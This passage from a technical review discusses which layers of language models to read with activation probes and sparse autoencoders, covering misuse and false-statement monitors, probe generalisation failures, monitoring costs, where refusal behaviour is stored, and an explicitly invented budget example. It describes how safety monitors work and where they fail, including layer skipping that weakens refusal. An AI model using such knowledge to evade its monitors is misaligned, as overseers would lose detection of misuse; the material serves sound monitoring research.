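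A probe that reads several layers jointly can also subtract one state from another. If its weights are −w for the state before a layer and w for the state after it, its score is w·f(x(l)), which measures only that layer's write. Layer A changed the second number by only 0.2. Suppose a write of this size occurs only for harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across all requests, while the second number varies between texts with a standard deviation of 5 for unrelated reasons. A probe on either state alone has at most a difference of 0.2 to detect against a standard deviation of 5, which is too small to be useful. Subtraction cancels the unrelated variation and leaves a difference of two standard deviations.

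Averaging the scores of separately trained probes can't subtract out unrelated variation, because each score already contains it. The all-layer probe on Claude had the weights to do this subtraction, but its results don't show whether it learned to.

### Which layers existing monitors read

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, LayerMix, averages a band of layers. It trains a probe for false statements at every layer, keeps the five with the best cross-validated AUC, and averages their outputs. The five usually form a contiguous run. Across three models and three datasets, the approaches they compared had these average AUCs:

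| Layers read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five selected layers, averaged | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, combined by attention | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |

The gain over the best single layer is tiny, as the calculation predicts for neighbouring layers with highly correlated errors. The method is useful mainly because nobody knows the best layer in advance. Lee and colleagues estimate that it would cut false alarms by 15–20% compared with always using the middle layer, when both catch 90% of the false statements. Averaging all layers did worse than using the best one, because poor layers counted as much as good ones. A joint probe can learn to give poor layers little weight, so this is consistent with the Anthropic result.

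The attention method in the table is CLAP, from Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. It compresses the last token's state at each layer to 128 numbers and treats the layers as a sequence, so that a small transformer can learn which layers to attend to. Suresh and colleagues trained it on several sampled answers to each question and tested it on others. In five models, its AUC was 0 to 2 points higher than that of the better last-layer probe. This is weak evidence for attending across layers, because the last layer is a poor one to probe and a single probe in the middle might have gained as much. The paper does report clearer gains over single-layer probes on questions from a new domain. CLAP's low score in the table may also be unfair, because Lee and colleagues tested it on prepared answers, while Suresh and colleagues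 designed it for answers that the model had generated.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. All their methods read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest methods train a separate probe on each layer, drop the layers where training went badly, and average the rest. The most elaborate, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers, so it can combine information from different tokens at different depths. But the simple methods read only one token, so comparing them with the axial probe can't show how much attention across layers contributes.

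Two other recent monitors each read a single layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed monitors now used in Gemini. Its probes read one fixed layer from the middle of the model, and the paper lists the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. Accuracy depended heavily on how a probe combined tokens. Two probes were trained only on short prompts and then tested on very long ones. The first took a weighted average over the whole prompt and missed 88% of attacks. The second scored short windows of tokens and took the highest score. It missed 3% of attacks but flagged about 1% of long harmless prompts.

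In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a monitor for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The monitor is a small recurrent network that carries a memory from token to token. It reads the state entering block 26, which they chose over blocks 23 and 30 using validation data. When they ran the same search for five other kinds of probe, two did best at block 26 and three at block 30, so the best layer can depend on the probe as well as the model.

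With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the recurrent probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations. A probe without memory detected 83.3%, with slightly fewer false alarms. These results and the Gemini results suggest that an engineer should decide how a probe combines tokens before adding layers.

| Study | Layers read | How they were chosen | How the probe combines them |
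|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | All | Comparison with smaller sets | A weight for every coordinate at every layer |
| Suresh and colleagues | All, at the last token | By design | Attention across layers |
| Lee and colleagues | Five | Cross-validation on labelled data | Average of separate probes |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Six, from 30% to 90% of depth | Even spacing | Average, joint projection or attention |
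| Kramár and colleagues | One, in the middle | Fixed in advance | – |
| Alfano and colleagues | One, block 26 | Validation on three candidates | – |

### Claims of a best depth

If the best layer were at the same relative depth in every model, nobody would have to search for it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues claim this in *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026). They averaged the difference between a model's states after correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then used that direction to pick answers to new questions. They report that the best depth was about 65–70% in five models, but they tested nothing shallower than 60%.

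The peak in accuracy is also less clear than claimed. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 61.1% at a depth of 65% and 60.6% at 70%. Gemma 2 2B scored 66.5% at the selected depth of 70%, but 67.8% at 75% in another comparison. For Llama 3.2 1B, the depth selected using the validation questions was 60%, where accuracy on the test questions was 44.7%. At 75%, the same method scored 53.2%, and a simpler direction that was expected to do worse scored 58.0%.

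Other studies found their best layers further forward. In Llama 3.1 8B, Armstrong and colleagues found the best depth was 65%, while Lee and colleagues detected false statements best at layer 14 of 32, or 44%. Lee and colleagues' method peaked at 50% in Mistral 7B and 64% in Qwen2.5 7B. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes worked best about halfway through Gemma. The middle of the model is a reasonable place to start a search, but the best depth varies enough across these results that a search is still needed.

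### Testing on data that differs

A search can still choose a bad layer if the test data resembles the training data too closely. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on true and false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, such as one saying that Paris is not in Australia, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

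A probe that had learned only whether the city and country match would behave this way, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. From the middle layers onwards, the probes classified both kinds of statement well. An engineer who looked only at the original test would have seen no difference between layers 5 and 15.

Poulis and colleagues traced the change by separating a general direction, which tracks truth regardless of negation, from a flipping direction, which reverses when the statement contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. An earlier study had analysed only layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in a two-dimensional space. According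 to Poulis and colleagues, that layer is halfway through the transition from the flipping direction to the general one.

The right layer to monitor also depended on the task. Truth became readable at much later layers for sums and for statements that required counting cities in a list than for simple facts. A monitor tuned to detect false statements about geography might therefore read too early a layer to catch wrong arithmetic.

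A probe that transfers well to one new dataset may still fail on the text it has to monitor in use. In one Qwen model, Lee and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of true and false answers. The average true–false direction from those pairs had an AUC of 0.477 on answers the model had written itself, no better than guessing. Testing other layers on the prepared pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem.

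A sensible approach is to train a probe at every third or fourth layer and test each one on several datasets that differ from the training data in ways that matter in use. For a harm monitor, these could include negated and disguised requests, other languages, long conversations and the model's own answers. The worst result at each layer matters as much as the average. If several neighbouring layers perform about equally well, the middle one is a safer choice than the one with the highest score, whose lead may be due to chance. Monitoring more layers is worthwhile only if it reduces missed detections at the same false-alarm rate on data not used to select the layers.

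### What a monitor costs

An all-layer linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per coordinate at each layer, so for L layers of width d it needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 377,000 for Gemma 3 27B, based on 46 layers and a width of 4,096. Those dimensions appear to be wrong, since Gilg and colleagues report a width of 5,376 and read layers up to 59. With 62 layers of that width, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. Either number is negligible beside the 8 billion operations per token that even a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need.

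Reading only one layer doesn't necessarily take less computation. Alfano and colleagues' probe needs about 688,000 operations per token because it first converts the 5,120 coordinates of its single layer into 64 learned features. A probe's design can affect the amount of computation as much as the number of layers does.

Serving a model with a probe takes more time or hardware than the probe's arithmetic alone would require. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until its score had arrived. With the probe on one of the same GPUs, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU for the probe reduced the loss in speed to 0.6% but meant using 25% more GPUs. A linear probe over all layers can avoid moving whole states, because each layer can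 compute its own part of the score and pass on a single number. Probes that attend across layers need the states, or compressed versions of them, in one place.

Storage is mostly a problem during training. At two bytes per number, the states from one layer of Beam for all 2.1 billion training tokens would fill about 22 terabytes, and each additional layer would add the same amount. Rerunning the model in each round of training avoids the storage but takes more computation. Kramár and colleagues kept states from only one layer, yet found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the stored states from texts of up to a million tokens no longer fit in their processors' memory.

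Labelled data can be the largest expense. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled conversations. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages and still saw improvement as they added more. Variety also helped. When they replaced part of their synthetic training data with real conversations and data from outside suppliers, keeping the total about the same, detection on those two sources rose from 0.698 to 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

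With few labels, a probe that reads more layers can perform worse because it has more weights to fit. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would have about 333,000. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three learned directions beat one that used every coordinate of a single layer when there were 200 or fewer examples, but the probe that used every coordinate was better with 500 or more. If labels are scarce, averaging a few small probes is safer than training one large probe on all the layers.

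## Dividing interpretability and monitoring effort across depth

A team that wants to understand a whole model usually can't study every layer equally closely. It can train linear probes at every layer, but SAEs usually take too much compute for that, so the team has to decide which layers to study with SAEs and how much effort to put into checking the others.

### Four ways to spend the budget

The simplest plan is to space SAEs evenly. This needs no similarity measurements, so misleading scores can't distort it, and Ghilardi and colleagues found that evenly spaced groups of layers did nearly as well as groups chosen by similarity. But even spacing can miss anything that exists at only a few layers. If SAEs are twelve layers apart, a feature that lasts for four layers has about a one-in-three chance of passing through a layer with an SAE.

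Putting the same effort into each layer's SAE also doesn't make the SAEs equally good. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 published SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They modelled reconstruction error as proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of features, and found that α varies between layers. Using four times as many features reduces the error by 24% if α is 0.2, but by only 13% if α is 0.1. The geometry of a layer's states, such as how many directions they vary in locally, predicted α better than depth did. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, so the estimates of α for individual layers are rough.

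Another plan is to group similar layers and train one SAE per group, which avoids learning the same features repeatedly. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined features from SAEs at several layers to initialise a crosscoder, and had to filter out repeats because many of the features represented much the same concept. If the SAE reads only one layer, the last in the group is a sensible choice, because whatever the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream is still there unless something has erased it. But similarity scores can miss a small change to the stream that determines the model's answer, so the SAE still has to be tested at the group's other layers.

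A team could also put more effort into layers where the model seems to change. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their residual-stream SAEs for Qwen3 1.7B preserved the model's predictions well at the first two layers, much less well at the next few, and gradually better after that. They suggest that these early layers are a transitional stage. But proposed stage boundaries conflict, and the behaviour a team cares about may depend on layers far from any of them.

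The fourth plan is to run lightweight probes at every layer and use the results to choose a few layers for intensive analysis. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) tested a similar shortcut for detecting toxic text. For each SAE feature, they subtracted the share of clean texts that activated it from the share of toxic texts that did, then scored each layer by its largest gap. The highest-scoring layer was usually the best, or close to the best, at detecting toxicity in new texts. Combining the best features from several layers helped most in languages where no single layer worked well. Their method needs an SAE at every layer, so it reduces the testing needed but not the SAE training. Linear probes could rank the layers without SAEs.

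This plan is the best default when the team knows which properties it is looking for. But a probe finds only labelled properties, and the model may not use a property at the layer where a probe detects it best. A few evenly spaced SAEs are a reasonable safeguard because they don't require anyone to guess which properties matter.

### What published SAE collections cover

Most published collections of SAEs for open models cover every layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They consider full coverage essential for circuit analysis, which traces how features at one layer produce features at later ones. The project used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one of these three places in a single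 layer of the 9B model took about 110 terabytes.

For the larger Gemma 2 27B, they covered only three of 46 layers, almost exactly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. For the two smaller models, they put their widest SAEs, with about a million features each, at the same relative depths.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs and transcoders, with two sizes at each of four places in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They also cite circuit analysis, and want to save other researchers from repeating the training. Earlier projects on proprietary models had concentrated on one layer. Anthropic chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million features, more than the roughly 21 million in all of Llama Scope.

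*Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with a wider range of SAE sizes at four depths. Its crosscoders read only the layers at those four depths, partly because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers covered. McDougall and colleagues give no reason for choosing these depths.

| Collection | Models covered at every layer | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
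| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 27B, and the widest SAEs for 2B and 9B, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of depth |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Extra SAE sizes and crosscoders at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of depth |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 24 to 64 layers | None |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Qwen3 8B, first nine layers so far |

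He, Wang and colleagues have covered nine layers of Qwen3 8B so far and plan to cover the rest. None of the five papers reports using layer similarity to choose layers.

Covering every layer makes sense for a public collection, because its makers can't know what users will ask. A team with one model and a specific question needs less. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs at a subset of layers for finding features linked to a behaviour, but transcoders at every layer for circuit analysis.

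### Where refusal is stored

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still become less safe. Refusal is therefore a good test of whether interpretability and monitoring can skip layers that can be removed without lowering those scores.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), looked for the weights responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and a counterpart of the same design without that training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its counterpart, then counted how many harmful requests the counterpart refused. Each main test used 30 requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the original counterpart had answered.

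MLP weights transferred far more refusal than attention weights did. In a larger test on the 28-layer pair, copying all the MLPs produced 61 refusals out of 100, compared with 8 for copying all the attention weights. Copying the MLPs also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. They ran this search on three sets of requests for each pair. The block at layers 8 to 11, counting from 0, came first in all six searches.

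The margins are tiny, though the consistency is striking. The block never led by more than one refusal out of 30, and in two of the searches it only tied for first, so Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting other safe answers. In the larger test, the block produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block produced 11. The two pairs also differed when they copied half of the layers at once, including the attention parts. In the 28-layer pair, the second half transferred more refusal than the first (44 against 24 out of 100), although the winning block is in the first half. In the 32-layer pair, the second half transferred almost none.

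In five of the six searches, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. In one search, refusals fell from 24 out of 30 with six of the seven blocks to 19 with all seven, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9 to 11. Some of the drops may be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random and a search that keeps picking the highest count tends to pick counts that were high by chance.

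The most useful result for planning comes from the 32-layer pair. On one set of requests, copying any one of the eight blocks alone produced no refusals, but copying six of them together produced 8 refusals out of 30. Testing the blocks only one at a time would have led to the conclusion that none of them mattered.

Zong and colleagues didn't measure how deleting these layers affects benchmark scores, so they didn't directly test the idea of saving effort by ignoring them. Li and Harris's results for FlexiDepth come closer to a test. Skipping layers barely lowered that model's MMLU score but made it answer many more disguised harmful requests, which is enough to reject the idea as a general rule. A good benchmark score after deleting a layer justifies ignoring that layer only when studying what the benchmark measures.

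Concentrating all the effort on layers 8 to 11 would also be a mistake. The transplants show which weights can transfer refusal to another model, but other experiments point to other layers. He, Wang and colleagues used an earlier method to choose where to steer refusal, and it selected layer 18 of the 28 in Qwen3 1.7B. Strengthening one SAE feature there raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.5% to 76% on one test. In Qwen3 4B, they chose layer 19, and refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 68.5% to 95%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 3% to 52%.

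### A worked budget for 28 layers

Suppose a team wants to know how a 28-layer model handles harmful requests and has 100 units of effort available. All the effort figures and results in this example are invented.

| Item | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Angular distance between all pairs of layers | 2 | 2 |
| Probes for three properties at every layer | 0.25 per layer | 7 |
| Deletion tests on 11 groups of layers | 1 per group | 11 |
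| Five shared SAEs | 10 each to train and label, 2 each to test | 60 |
| Reserve | – | 20 |

The team keeps layers 1 and 28, the first and last, separate because the ends of a model tend to be unusual. It divides the other 26 layers into nine groups: 2–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12, 13–15, 16–18, 19–21, 22–24 and 25–27. It then checks the largest angular distance inside each group and splits any group where that distance exceeds the team's limit. In this example, all nine pass. An SAE for each group and each end layer would take 132 units, so some won't get one.

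The team trains probes at all 28 layers and tests them on data that differs from the training data. For the monitor, the team should also try one joint probe on all layers, since that worked best for Cunningham and colleagues.

**Place three SAEs by spacing.** These cover layers 4–6, 13–15 and 22–24, whatever the probes show.

To decide where to place two SAEs, the team deletes each group in turn and measures benchmark accuracy and refusals. The results for the six groups still without an SAE are as follows.

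| Layers deleted | Benchmark accuracy lost | Drop in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 35 points | 60 points |
| 7–9 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 10–12 | 1 point | 22 points |
| 16–18 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 19–21 | 1 point | 15 points |
| 25–27 | 3 points | 6 points |

Deleting layers 2–3 breaks the model, so the resulting drop in refusals is weak evidence about refusal in particular. The two remaining SAEs should go to layers 10–12 and 19–21. A team that looked only at benchmark accuracy would have put these two groups last. If the probes had worked best on a different group, the team would have had to weigh that group, which would suit a monitor, against the groups whose deletion changes refusals, which are better places to look for the mechanism.

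**The reserve is for checks outside the plan.** Before training the last two SAEs, the team uses eight units to delete eight pairs of groups that seemed unimportant on their own. The other 12 units go to training an SAE at one layer, chosen at random from the 13 that no SAE covers. If something important exists at only three of those layers, the chance of choosing one of them is 23%, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the plan has missed nothing.

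The result most likely to change this plan is a large joint effect. Suppose deleting layers 7–9 and 16–18 together lowers refusals of harmful requests by 30 points, when the separate drops were 4 and 5. If benchmark accuracy holds up, so that the model hasn't broken down overall, one of the last two SAEs should go to one of these groups instead of layers 19–21. The plan should also change if a shared SAE fails at one of its layers, or if the randomly placed SAE has features for harmful requests that the others lack. Either result would justify smaller groups or more SAEs, even if that means narrowing the question.

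The team could have trained eight evenly spaced SAEs with all 100 units. Because it set some units aside for the measurements and the reserve, it trained two fewer, counting the random one. That seems a reasonable trade, because without the deletion tests the team would not have known that layers 10–12 warranted an SAE.

### When to redo the plan

The SAEs may still work after fine-tuning, but the team should repeat the measurements that take less compute. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B disturbed the chat version's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version. He, Shu and colleagues found that using base-model SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct caused no significant degradation at any layer except the last.

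These tests could still miss something important. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may add chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token, so their absence would barely affect a loss-based test. Refusal features could be among them. For the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' SAEs further on conversations. In the worked budget, repeating the probes, the deletion tests and the SAE tests would take 28 units, and only SAEs that fail would need retraining.

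Pruning changes the groups, so the team has to measure the distances again and repeat the probe and deletion tests. If the team deletes layers 16–18 without healing the model, only the SAEs at layers 19–21 and 22–24 need new tests, but if it also heals the model, all five SAEs do.

A new architecture needs a new plan, even if it has the same number of layers. The opposite results for the two halves in Zong and colleagues' pairs suggest that layer numbers from one model are at most a guess about where to look in another. The Qwen Team found that, even within one family, the best layers for detecting toxic text in other languages were deeper in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 1.7B. The old plan can still supply the labelled data and the tests, which may take the most work to make.
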